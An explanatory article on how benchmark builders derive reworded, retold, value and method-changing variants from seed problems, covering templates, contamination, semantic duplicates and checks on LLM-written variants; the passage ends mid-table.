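# Generating Variant Problems from a Seed Problem for AI Benchmarks: Methods, Contamination and Diversity

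## What is a variant problem, and why do benchmark builders make them?

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each question, called an item, usually comes with a reference solution, which is a worked answer or, in programming, a correct program. To grade the model, researchers compare its final number with the reference number, or run its program on test inputs and check the output. Both methods are easy to automate, which is one reason most research on variant problems is in mathematics and programming.

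The usual score is accuracy. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of guidance from the US standards agency, describes it as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. A model that solves 170 of 200 items has an accuracy of 85%. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they may solve an item on one run and miss it on the next. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) therefore ran every item at least five times and averaged the share of correct runs per item over all items. An item solved on four of five runs contributes 0.8 to the average.

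NIST points out that this number can stand for either benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, or generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators often want to know generalized accuracy, since few people need the answers to those particular 200 problems. They can learn more about it by making more questions of the same kind.

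### One seed and four variants

A variant is a new problem derived from an existing one. The existing problem and its solution make up the seed, and a seed and all its variants form a family. For programming puzzles, *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) requires a seed to have a well-posed statement, a reference program that solves it, and graded tests. For school arithmetic, a two-sentence problem and its numerical answer are enough. The seed in the first row below yields one variant of each of four types.

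| Type | Problem | What stays fixed | Does the old answer hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Maya buys 5 packs of 12 pencils and gives 18 pencils to her class. How many pencils does she have left? | – | 5 × 12 − 18 = 42 |
| Reworded | Pencils come in packs of 12. After buying 5 packs, Maya hands 18 pencils to her class. How many remain? | Story, numbers, calculation | Yes, 42 |
| Retold | A baker fills 5 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 18 rolls. How many rolls are left? | Numbers, calculation | Yes, 42 |
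| Value | Omar buys 7 packs of 15 pencils and gives 24 pencils to his class. How many pencils does he have left? | Method | No: 7 × 15 − 24 = 81 |
| Method-changing | Pencils come in packs of 12. Maya wants to give 18 pencils to each of 7 friends. How many packs must she buy? | Setting and much of the wording | No: 7 × 18 = 126, and 126 ÷ 12 = 10.5, which rounds up to 11 |

Rewording is usually the safest of these changes, but it can still break a problem. If "gives 18 pencils to her class" becomes "gives her classmates 18 pencils each", the answer is no longer 42, and the problem can't be solved without knowing the size of the class. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, warn that aggressive rewording can also cause a subtler change by shifting a problem's unstated assumptions, which makes it much easier or harder.

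Retelling changes a problem's facts as well as its wording. Singh and colleagues turned a problem about a spreading infection into one about a spreading rumour, keeping the same numbers and arithmetic. This lets benchmark builders reuse the original answer key, as long as the new story supports the original calculation. A retelling in which a total of 18 passengers get off five 12-seat buses would be unsound, because nothing in it establishes that every seat was taken.

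A value variant keeps the method and changes names or numbers. The answer is still 42 if only the name changes, but new numbers usually require a new answer. A program can calculate it if the builder has written the problem as a template, which is a text with blanks and rules for filling them. Even this simple problem needs such rules, because 2 packs of 5 pencils would leave Maya with −8 pencils.

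The method-changing variant keeps Maya, the packs of 12 and the 18 pencils, so a hasty reader could mistake it for a value variant. But the seed's method (packs times pack size, minus pencils given away) gives the wrong answer, 7 × 12 − 18 = 66. The solver has to find the total number of pencils needed, divide by the pack size, and round up to a whole pack.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains handwritten variants of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Each seed problem has two slightly edited versions, one that the original method still solves and one that it doesn't. In one seed, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. Of the 120 possible trios, 10 sit in consecutive seats, so the chance of picking one is 1/12. The method-changing version puts the presenters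 in order and requires the first to sit beside the second and the second beside the third. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 qualify, since the second presenter can sit in any of ten places and the other two can take the neighbouring seats in two ways. The answer is now 1/36, and a solver who still counts unordered trios gets it wrong.

The boundaries between these types are not always clear. *Question Begets Question* (2026), a method for generating competition-mathematics problems, includes an "inverse problem" among its changes. For the pencil seed, an inverse might be: "Maya buys some packs of 12 pencils, gives away 18 pencils and has 42 left. How many packs did she buy?" The solver adds and then divides, (42 + 18) ÷ 12 = 5, whereas the seed required multiplying and then subtracting. Whether this is a new method or the old one in reverse depends on how narrowly "method" is defined. The names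 for the types also vary. *EngiBench* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses the single label "perturbed" for both changed numbers and changed wording, although changing the numbers invalidates the answer key and changing the wording should not.

### What builders want from them

The most obvious reason to make variants is cost. Sun and colleagues report that GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by domain experts, cost more than $120,000, or over $260 a question. Humanity's Last Exam, a later and harder test, had a $500,000 budget for collecting questions. Deriving variants from existing questions spreads that cost over more items. *AlgoBench* (2026) started from 300 competitive-programming problems, produced 1,212 candidate variants, and kept 598 after quality checks, or nearly two for each seed. About half the candidates failed, so usable variants still cost money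 to produce.

More items make a score more precise. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, notes that the number of items determines a test's statistical power, its ability to detect a real difference between models. It also recommends diversity, so that a quirk shared by many items does not skew the result. Variants add to the number of items much more than to their diversity. An evaluator learns less from ten versions of the pencil problem than from ten unrelated problems, because a model that has trouble with "packs of" will have trouble with all ten versions.

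Other builders want to know whether a model still succeeds when the problem changes. If a model solves the seed and fails when the pencils become rolls, its success on the seed was fragile, whatever the cause. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Its 544 prompts come in families of four, each built from a seed prompt. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on repeated tries and across the close variants in a family.

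Probability alone explains part of that fall. A model that makes random errors on 3% of prompts would get four in a row right about 89% of the time, even if no variant were harder than its seed. The stricter score is still useful to anyone who plans to rely on the model without checking its work, which is the use Kelly and colleagues have in mind.

The most debated reason for making variants is to replace items that may have leaked. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and popular benchmarks are on the web. Sun and colleagues define benchmark data contamination as the inclusion of a benchmark's test samples in the training set; the term also covers close equivalents of those samples. A contaminated model may recall an answer it was supposed to work out. Builders can keep questions or answers private, as NAAIMES suggests, but that comes too late for a test that has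 been public for years. They can also pay to write a new test or alter the old one, which is tempting when the old one is good. Sun and colleagues cite GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems similar to the pencil seed, as a benchmark that represents its subject well and that nobody would want to retire just because it is well known.

A published set of variants can leak too, so Singh and colleagues designed their method to write different variants on every run. *Revive Legacy Scientific Reasoning Benchmark by Growing Perturbation* proposes to package changes to a problem's numbers and story as modules that could refresh many old benchmarks.

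### Exact and semantic duplicates

How much protection a variant gives depends on what counts as having seen a problem before. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of duplicate in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. An exact duplicate is a training item that contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate differs in wording or setting but shares the test item's logical core, "so that learning to solve it suffices to solve the test item". They call training on semantic duplicates soft contamination. If the pencil seed is on the test, a web page that reproduces it is an exact duplicate, and the baker's rolls problem is a semantic duplicate.

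Under this definition, a training problem counts if it contains everything needed to solve the seed, even if it is harder. For example, a problem in which Maya also buys some loose pencils before giving 18 away counts. A problem that ends with finding the number of pencils in 5 packs of 12 does not, because it supplies only the first step.

Spiesberger and colleagues give a real example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The test item asks for a program that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. The benchmark's own solution keeps a stack of lists still to unpack. A document in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, contains a solution that uses a function that calls itself on each inner list. The two programs share almost no lines, so a search for matching strings would miss the pair.

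Researchers find such pairs using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. To calculate it, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction.

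The formula also works on plain word counts. "5 packs of 12 pencils" and "5 trays of 12 rolls" have five words each, counting numerals as words, and share three of them ("5", "of" and "12"), which gives 3/5, or 0.6. "7 packs of 15 pencils" also shares three words with the original, so it scores 0.6 too. Both variants are equally far from the seed by word count, though only the first keeps its answer. Embeddings reflect meaning as well as shared words, and the two measures can rank the same variants differently. Singh and colleagues found that, by word count, problems with swapped names and numbers tended to be closer to their seeds than paraphrases were, while paraphrases were closest by embedding.

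Neither measure shows whether two problems need the same method. For each edited problem, Huang and colleagues ranked all 279 seeds by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to that of the edited problem. They then averaged the reciprocal of the true seed's rank, so a score of 1 would mean the true seed always came first. The score was 0.995 for edits that preserved the seed's method and 0.986 for edits that made it fail, so both kinds of edited problem had embeddings very similar to their seeds'. For this reason, Spiesberger and colleagues used similarity only to collect candidates and had a language model judge whether each was a true duplicate.

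Finding a duplicate of a test item in the training data does not show how it affected the model's score. To measure the effect, researchers use fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small, chosen set of examples after its main training. They contaminate the model on purpose by fine-tuning it on test items or duplicates of them, then compare its scores before and after.

### The same problem as fresh test and as leak

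Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, needed contaminated models to test a method of detecting contamination. They made the contaminating data by rewriting test items in four ways: replacing the names and objects, moving the problem to a new scenario, drawing new numbers and recomputing the solution, or rearranging the narrative. Benchmark builders use almost the same operations to make fresh test items. Developers use related operations to produce large amounts of training data. *Question Begets Question*, for example, does this from seed problems and their reference solutions.

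Omar's problem, with its 7 packs of 15, is a new item on a test because no model can have memorized its answer, 81, from the seed. But in a training set it is a semantic duplicate of the seed, Maya's problem, because a model that learns to solve it can solve Maya's too. Likewise, a model that trained on Maya's problem has trained on a semantic duplicate of Omar's and of every other value variant that a builder might derive from the seed.

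This hardly matters for the pencil problem, which tests whether a pupil can multiply and subtract in a short story. A pupil who learned to do that from one exercise and used it on the next would have learned what the teacher intended. But it matters a great deal for a competition problem whose whole difficulty lies in one trick. Changing the numbers makes the old answer useless, but a model that learned the trick from the seed can still use it.

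## How does a template turn one solved problem into many?

To write a value variant by hand, someone has to change the numbers and work out the new answer. A template automates both steps, with rules that fill the blanks in the text and a program that computes the answer. A person writes the template once, and a computer can then generate as many variants as the rules allow.

### A template for the pencil problem

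The builder first marks the parts of the seed that can change without changing the solution method. In "Maya buys 5 packs of 12 pencils and gives 18 pencils to her class", these are the name and the three numbers, and "her" has to match the name. Each marked part becomes a blank with a set of allowed values.

| Blank | Value in the seed | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Maya | 20 names, each with its pronoun |
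| p, packs bought | 5 | 2 to 9 |
| s, pencils in a pack | 12 | 6, 8, 10, 12 or 20 |
| g, pencils given away | 18 | 1 to 30, but fewer than p × s |

Most of these limits are common sense. Pencils might come in packs of 12 but are unlikely to come in packs of 17. Starting p at 2 keeps "packs" plural. Since g can be 1, the builder also needs a rule that prints "1 pencil" instead of "1 pencils". The condition in the last row restricts three blanks jointly so that the answer stays above zero.

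Next, the builder turns the solution into a program. The seed's 5 × 12 − 18 = 42 becomes p × s − g. To make a variant, the computer draws a name and three numbers at random, draws again if the numbers break the condition, fills in the text, and stores the problem with its answer. Finally, the builder checks that the program returns 42 for the seed's values.

Without the condition, there would be 8 × 5 × 30 = 1,200 sets of numbers. The condition rules out 81 of them (for instance, with two packs of 6, Maya can give away at most 11 pencils), leaving 1,119. With 20 possible names, that makes 22,380 different texts.

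The same method solves every problem. Thirteen of the 1,119 sets of values, including the seed's, give the answer 42, as do three packs of 20 with 18 given away. A builder who worries about memorized answers can add a condition that excludes sets with that answer.

### Checking more than the seed's answer

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this method to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of its test problems into templates by marking the variables in each and adding conditions. A common condition was divisibility, so that a problem about sharing sweets among children, for example, would have a whole-number answer. They then drew 50 instances from each template, producing 5,000 problems that form 50 parallel tests, each with one variant of every seed.

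Comparing the program's answer with the seed's can miss errors in a template. In the pencil template, if the builder forgets to replace the 18 in the solution and writes p × s − 18, the program still returns 42 for the seed but is wrong for nearly every variant. The builder can also leave an original value in the text. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore also had a computer confirm that none of the original values remained in a template, and that the original values satisfied all its conditions. They read ten random instances of each template themselves. After running their models, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

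Language models can help build templates. For *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) prompted a model to find the variables in each GSM8K test problem, rewrite the problem with blanks, and write the solution as a program. Experts checked that the blanks matched the program's inputs and ran the program on the original numbers. If either check failed, the model tried again. The model then proposed a range for each variable, and crowd workers and experts reviewed the results. They changed about 60% of the ranges, in one case because the model had allowed a fractional number of bolts. They also corrected 15% of the programs, even though those programs had already reproduced the seed's answer. In the process, they found seven GSM8K problems with wrong published answers.

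The rules that draw a template's values can also be wrong. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) converts part of the MATH competition collection into a "functional benchmark", in which each problem becomes three small programs that write the question, compute the answer and draw the inputs. In one seed, a spinner has four equal sections numbered 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another has five sections numbered 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The solver needs the probability that the product of the two spins is a two-digit even number. The published program correctly returns 7/20 for those numbers. But the program that draws new inputs can add numbers to the first spinner while the wording keeps the phrase "four equal sections", so a variant could describe a spinner with four sections and seven labels. Running the template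 on the seed's values can't expose this error, because those values don't pass through the program that draws new inputs.

### Choosing the numbers

Values allowed by the template can still make a poor variant. In one GSM8K problem, Marisa gets $5 of pocket money each day, buys four lollipops at 25 cents each, and saves the rest, so she has $20 after five days. A VarBench variant changes the values to $68 a day, five lollipops at 52 cents each, and 76 days, so the answer is (68 − 5 × 0.52) × 76 = $4,970.40. The method is the same, but the arithmetic is much harder and the allowance is unrealistic. A model could set up this variant correctly and still fail it because of a multiplication error.

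Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to avoid this by keeping their ranges close to the numbers in GSM8K, because they wanted to test reasoning, not arithmetic. Hong, Wu and colleagues had the same concern about RV-Bench, their benchmark in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, and adjusted the size of the numbers and the conceptual difficulty by hand for each of its 230 question-generating functions. Half the functions come from MATH and half from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each function produces five questions, 1,150 in total.

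Competition problems make such adjustments harder because their authors often choose numbers that work out neatly. One RV-Bench seed has a right triangle whose short sides are 10 and 24. The solver must find the cosine of the angle between the side of length 10 and the line from the right-angled corner to the midpoint of the hypotenuse. That midpoint is equally far from all three corners, so the angle equals the triangle's angle at the other end of the side of length 10. Its cosine is 10 divided by the hypotenuse, which is 26 because 10² + 24² = 26², so the answer is 10/26, or 5/13.

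The template draws both short sides from 5 to 30. Most pairs don't give a whole-number third side, so the program rounds its answer to two decimal places. With sides of 16 and 10, it returns 0.85. The geometry is unchanged, but the solver now has to work out an awkward square root, and the answer is no longer a neat fraction. A builder who wanted to keep the fraction could allow only pairs with a whole-number third side, but that would leave far fewer variants.

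Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, a benchmark of university-level symbolic mathematics, put letters into a problem before they put in new numbers. They started from 100 seeds, such as integrals, limits and differential equations, and inserted between two and five letters into each by hand. They illustrate the idea with a standard integral:

∫ x²eˣ dx = eˣ(x² − 2x + 2)

Putting a letter F into the exponent gives a more general problem with a more general answer:

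∫ x²e^(Fx) dx = e^(Fx)(F²x² − 2Fx + 2) / F³

The solver needs one extra substitution, but the main technique is still integration by parts. The general answer now serves as the solution program. For example, setting F = 3 gives e^(3x)(9x² − 6x + 2)/27 without further integration. Shalyt and colleagues would not accept a letter in the exponent of x, as in x^(2B)eˣ, because the answer then involves the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and the solver needs new skills.

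A computer removes letters from each handmade version in every possible combination. A problem with four added letters yields four versions with three letters, six with two, and four with one. The computer also produces 14,590 numeric variants by replacing letters with random whole numbers of a chosen length, up to ten digits, so an evaluator can measure separately how longer numbers affect the score.

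More than half of the full benchmark's 35,368 problems (19,330) come from a different operation, in which the computer replaces letters with complicated expressions that equal 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax). These problems are harder to simplify, but they have the same answers as the seed.

### Which seeds can become templates?

The pencil problem is easy to convert because its solution is already a formula. Other solutions have to be generalized first. One MATH problem asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are put in random order. The reference solution treats the E's as a single block and finds that they are together in 2/7 of the arrangements, so the answer is 5/7. Whoever wrote the template had to notice that the answer depends only on the number of letters. For n letters with exactly two E's, it is (n − 2)/n. The program can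 then generate strings of 6 to 16 letters, most of which are not real words. For a nine-letter string, the answer is 7/9.

Srivastava and colleagues converted 2,060 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, or 41.2%. They chose problems that at least one of their models had solved in the original form, because under their scoring rule a model that fails the original fails the problem, however it does on the variants. The 41.2% is therefore not an estimate of how many problems can be converted. They planned to convert the rest later.

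Even some of the problems that Srivastava and colleagues attempted allowed no variation. A problem posed entirely in letters has no numbers to redraw, and others make sense in only one form. The researchers marked these as static, meaning that every "variant" is the original problem. Of the 541 problems that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, solved in every version, 239 were static.

The proportion is smaller for harder problems. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, an annual contest for undergraduates in North America. The team added a small final step to 221 of them to give each a single definite answer, because a program can only grade a problem that has one. One original problem asks which whole numbers n have a certain property. The answer is 1 and every number that leaves a remainder of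 2 when divided by 4. The revised problem asks for the sum of the first k numbers with that property, so a solver still has to find the pattern to reach the answer, 2k² − 4k + 3.

The team made templates from 100 of the 522 problems, or 19.2%. They left out problems that had no constants, problems whose constants were essential, and problems whose solutions did not generalize. One problem that converted well asks how many grid points with both coordinates between 0 and 2011 cannot be the end of a path called a growing spiral. The answer is 10,053. The constant 2011 was just the year of the competition, so the template replaces it with another number, N. Adding up the excluded points in the reference solution gives 5N − 2 for any large N, so the program that computes the answer is a one-line formula. When N is 4680, for instance, the answer is 23,398.

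Only 37 of the 100 Putnam templates change constants. The other 63 rename the variables and reword the text, so the answer stays the same and a model that remembers it can still give it. Gulati and colleagues' description of their variations as an unlimited supply of unseen problems fits the 37 much better than the 63. About 7% of the original 522 problems became templates that can produce new answers.

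Programming exercises are easier in this respect, because a correct program already handles many inputs. For one exercise in RV-Bench, the original LeetCode task is to write a program that counts the ways to share candies among children when no child may have more than a fixed number. Hong and colleagues keep such a program as their answer key and ask the model for a single count, such as the number of ways to share 6 candies among 4 children if each can have at most 2. The program returns 10. This turns the coding exercise into a mathematics question, and any sensible choice of the three numbers gives another.

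### Templates that change the method

In engineering, changing a number in a problem can change which equation is needed as well as the arithmetic, even if the wording stays the same. One example is calculating the pressure lost when water flows through a pipe. If the flow is slow and smooth, an engineer can calculate the friction as 64 divided by the Reynolds number, a quantity that grows with the speed of the flow. If the flow is fast enough to become turbulent, that formula fails, and the engineer needs another one that usually includes the roughness of the pipe.

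*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) has 150 templates, 30 for each of five branches of engineering. Experts wrote them from engineering textbooks and handbooks, not from particular seed problems. Each template draws realistic values, redraws them if the situation is physically impossible, and computes the answer and every intermediate quantity. The values can change the physical regime, the governing equation and the solution steps. A single template can therefore produce both value variants and method-changing variants, provided its program contains every method its ranges might require.

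More branches in a program leave more room for mistakes, and Gull and colleagues point out that an error in a template recurs in every problem made from it. They automatically checked 500 instances of each template to confirm, among other things, that each printed calculation followed from its printed numbers. All 150 templates passed. Three language models then reviewed the templates, and 147 passed after revisions.

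Human experts were stricter. In their first round, they rejected 15 of those 147 templates by majority vote, with three experts assigned to each template. To check that the experts were paying attention, Gull and colleagues had hidden four deliberately defective templates in each branch, and every expert rejected all four. The experts also solved one instance of each template by hand before seeing the stored solution. It took six rounds for all 150 templates to get unanimous approval. This much checking takes a lot of expert work, but it may be worthwhile because a single approved template can generate thousands of problems.

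### Radicals and incidentals

Test publishers worked on this method long before there were language models to test. They call it automatic item generation and call a template an item model. Gierl and Lai (2025) compare an item model to a mould, from which a computer can produce hundreds or thousands of test questions. *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* (Bejar, Lawless and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea to work from 1968 in which Wells Hively and colleagues wrote rules that defined every question a test on some subject could contain.

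Like benchmark builders, the publishers wanted cheaper questions and fewer leaks, but they also needed scores from different versions of an exam to be comparable. For that, a publisher has to know how hard each question is, which normally means trying it out on a sample of people first. If all the questions from one item model are equally hard, the publisher can measure the difficulty once and skip the trials for the rest.

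The field distinguishes between radicals, which are features that change a question's difficulty, and incidentals, which are surface features that don't. The terms are associated with the psychologist Sidney Irvine, who co-edited an early collection, *Item Generation for Test Development* (Irvine and Kyllonen, 2002). In *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering*, Gierl, Zhou and Alves (2008) explain the difference with a problem in which Ann has paid $1,525 to plant a square lawn at $45 per square metre, and the student must find the length of a side. Dividing the total by the price per square metre gives an area of about 33.9 square metres, so each side is about 5.8 metres long.

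They treat the payment and the price as incidentals. The shape is a radical, because if the lawn is circular and the question asks for its radius, the solver must also divide by π before taking the square root. In this literature, "variants" are questions of differing difficulty, and equally hard ones are "isomorphs". Their printed item model allows prices of $30 or $40, which excludes the $45 in the original problem. Checking the seed's values against the template's rules would have caught this error.

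The distinction between radicals and incidentals does not exactly match whether the method changes. A longer number can make a problem harder while the method stays the same. Even the pencil template produces problems that vary in difficulty this way. A child has to borrow from the tens column to work out 60 − 18 but not 48 − 6, and both subtractions occur among the template's 1,119 sets of values.

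Bejar and colleagues tested whether item models could keep difficulty steady in practice, using the mathematics section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. They modelled 147 questions from a pool of 408. They favoured questions that examinees were most likely to see, and left out those that would have produced only a few instances. They also skipped sets of questions about tables and charts, because making invented data look credible would have taken too much work.

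One of their models shows how a condition can control the answer as well as the story. The seed gives a map scale of 1 centimetre to 30 kilometres and asks which is greater, 60 centimetres or the map distance between two cities 2,000 kilometres apart. The map distance is greater, at about 66.7 centimetres. The model varies the scale and the distance between the cities, calculates the map distance, and rounds it down to a multiple of ten to get the length for comparison. With the same scale and cities 4,000 kilometres apart, the map distance is about 133 centimetres and the comparison length is 130. The map distance is always the correct choice, and the two lengths stay fairly close.

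The team gave 277 people one of three test forms, each made from the same 20 item models with different values. The difficulties of matching questions correlated at 0.80 to 0.88 across the forms (1 is a perfect linear match). In a separate test in which half to three-quarters of the questions came from item models, scores correlated with people's earlier GRE scores at 0.87, about as well as two sittings of the GRE correlate with each other. However, the participants were much stronger at mathematics than the average GRE candidate, so the study provides less evidence about weaker candidates.

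Whether a feature is incidental can depend on who is taking the test. Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, made 612 picture-based mathematics questions from 48 item models and analysed data from 35,058 pupils in Luxembourg. In some questions they kept the mathematics fixed and changed only the setting, which they expected not to affect difficulty. For questions on numbers and operations, the setting did affect difficulty in six of the seven item models they could test in Grade 1, seven of eight in Grade 3 and two of eight in Grade 5. The effect of some mathematical features also faded. Carrying a digit in addition, for example, affected difficulty in Grade 3 but not in Grade 5. Since the same change can affect younger and older pupils differently, a benchmark builder can't assume that a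 language model will react like either group.

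## How do language models write variants, and how are the variants checked?

A template can change only the words and numbers in its blanks. Turning a problem about Maya's pencils into one about a baker's rolls requires new text, which a language model can write in seconds. But language models make mistakes that a template's fixed wording prevents, such as attaching a number to the wrong object, so builders who use them have to find and discard the bad variants.

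### What the writing model sees

The builder can show the model the seed's question, final answer, worked solution, or some combination of these. This choice limits what the model can safely change.

A model given only the seed question can safely reword or retell it, but can't safely change its numbers. Adding the final answer gives the model something to check against, but reveals little about the solution method. An answer of 42, for example, could be the number of pencils in 6 boxes of 7, or the result of many other calculations.

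*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has OpenAI's GPT-5 write templates without human help, then uses the seed's answer to check them. The model gets up to 20 attempts per seed.

A worked solution shows the model every step, so the model can change a specific step, or keep them all and invent a new story. *Question Begets Question* gives the model both the seed question and its solution. A benchmark builder can also show the model only the solution. The model then can't copy the question's wording, but it has to guess any fact that the solution leaves out.

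A seed answer without steps leaves even more to guess. Singh and colleagues tried their method, GSM-SEM, on puzzles about when someone could have gone somewhere. In one seed, the question is when Emily could have gone to the soccer field. The answer is 2pm to 8pm, because witnesses account for her until 2pm and the field closes at 8pm. In the variant, the question is what period covers both a restaurant's happy hour, from 2pm to 5pm, and its dinner service, from 5pm to 10pm. The correct answer is 2pm to 10pm, but the answer key still has 8pm as the end time.

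### From 1,000 drafts to 685 variants

For their main test set, Singh and colleagues start from the 100 GSM8K problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues made into templates. Five models, three from Meta's Llama series and two from OpenAI's GPT series, together write ten drafts for each problem.

One prompt gives the model a seed's worked solution without the question, and the model must write a question that the solution correctly answers. For Maya's problem, the solution would be something like "5 × 12 = 60 pencils, and 60 − 18 = 42 are left". Another prompt gives the model only the question, and the model must change the core facts but keep the numbers and the underlying problem. In the prompt's example, 100 cookies for 6 nephews, minus 4 that a husband takes, become 100 cupcakes for 6 cousins, minus 4 that spoil. Drafts written from the solution can stray further from the seed than drafts written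 from the question, which keep more of the seed's structure.

A program then compares the numbers in each draft with those in the seed and rejects drafts that don't match. It would reject a draft in which a baker fills 5 trays with 15 rolls each, but would wrongly accept one in which the baker fills 5 trays with 18 rolls each and sells 12. All three numbers are present in that draft, but the answer has changed to 78.

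Next, an LLM judge, GPT-4o, reads each draft with the seed's answer and replies "True" if the answer looks correct. Two reviewers first labelled 70 drafts, and the team wrote the judge's prompt to follow the same criteria. Validation removed 20% of the 1,000 drafts. GPT-4o was also one of the five models that wrote drafts, so it judged some of its own work.

To ensure that the remaining drafts differ enough from the seed and from each other, the team calculates the cosine similarity of their word counts and drops any draft that scores above 0.85 against the seed or a variant it has already kept. A version of Maya's problem that only changes her name to Omar and adjusts the pronouns scores 0.89, so the team drops it. The baker's problem scores about 0.27 and stays. This step removed another 10% of the drafts. It doesn't check correctness, so a nonsensical draft passes easily if its words are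 new.

An optional "strictness filter" then makes the set harder. Three reference models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) try each variant, and it stays if some succeed and others fail. If all three get the same result, the team suspects that the variant is too easy and keeps it only if its similarity to the seed falls within a chosen band (0.40 to 0.60 in the main setting). The unfiltered set has 685 variants. The main setting keeps 300 of them, and the strictest setting, which drops every variant on which the models agree, keeps 111.

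Choosing variants this way affects any comparison with the seeds, which don't go through the filter. The average drop in accuracy from seeds to variants grows from 2.3 points without the filter to 12.0 points at the strictest setting, and at least part of that growth comes from the selection. The filter also selects for ambiguous problems, not just hard ones, because models tend to disagree on both.

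Finally, people read every variant. Singh and colleagues report two reviewers per item in their main text but three in an appendix. In the appendix's account, a majority vote settled disagreements after someone solved the variant again from scratch. The reviewers checked that each variant kept the seed's key numbers and answer, and that it made sense, which would rule out a shark walking on a road, for example. In one version of the set, they rejected 20 of 518 variants (3.9%), all because the numbers or the answer no longer fitted, and three of these also made no sense.

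GSM-SEM claims as an advantage that anyone can generate fresh variants without relabelling them. But if nobody reviewed a fresh set, about 3.9% of its items would probably be defective too. That share is larger than the 2.3-point fall on the unfiltered set, so defective items could account for a fall of that size on unreviewed variants.

### A new story for the same program

*DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) applies retelling to short Python exercises from HumanEval (164 exercises) and a cleaned version of MBPP (427 exercises). It changes only the description of each exercise and keeps the reference program and tests the same.

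Four "agents" divide the work, and most of them are separate prompts to the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One agent proposes real-world scenarios, such as maintaining a fleet of vehicles or recommending lessons to students. Another picks a scenario and gives each input of the program a role in it. This step requires the type of each input, such as number, text or list. Python programs often don't specify types, so ordinary code infers them from the values in the tests. A third agent rewrites the description to fit the scenario. With 50 scenarios and 50 sets of roles for each, one exercise can have up to 2,500 settings.

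The last agent checks whether the old and new descriptions have the same meaning and whether the seed's program solves the new problem. If either answer is no, the process starts again.

In one seed, the solver has to split a string of words separated by commas or spaces and return the words. In the variant, the solver is a developer of a recommendation system that looks for keywords in social media posts. The variant is more than twice as long as the seed, and the solver has to write a function that handles both separators while "preserving each distinct word". A solver could read that phrase as an instruction to drop repeated words, which the seed doesn't require. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their variants contain excess information that might confuse a reader.

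Running the code can't expose this kind of mistake, because the program and its tests haven't changed and the program will still pass. The team therefore had two graduate students compare a random sample of variants with their seeds and discuss any disagreements. They found about 95% of the pairs consistent. When a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote the variants, the figure fell to 83%.

### Writing variants by hand

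Method-changing variants are harder to automate because neither the seed's answer nor its solution applies to them. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues recruited 12 PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds to write the variants and their answers.

The annotators had to edit each seed as little as possible, so that a model that recognized the problem might reuse the original method. When they wanted that method to still work, they mostly changed numbers, though they sometimes asked for a related quantity or removed a constraint that didn't matter. They could make the method fail by, for example, raising the degree of a polynomial so that it no longer factorized easily, removing a symmetry the method relied on, or making a number too large for a solver to try every case.

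Every edit also had to change the answer, whereas GSM-SEM keeps the seed's answer. Changing the answer stops a model from reusing a memorized one, but the new answers have to be checked. Each annotator checked their own work, and a second annotator checked each answer independently. The team then rechecked every problem on which the annotated answer differed from that of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and confirmed the annotated answer each time. Going by o1-mini's final scores, this was about 74 of the 558 variants. This last check would have missed any problem on which the annotators and o1-mini gave the same wrong answer.

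### What can go wrong, and which checks find it

A variant can have the wrong answer, more than one reasonable reading, or conditions that nothing can satisfy. It can also be sound but much easier or harder than its seed, which matters if the builder wants to compare the two.

| Defect | Example | Check most likely to catch it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 7 packs of 15, 24 given away, stored answer 42 | Running a program, or solving the problem again without seeing the key | A program that solves a different problem from the one in the text; a mistake that both solvers make |
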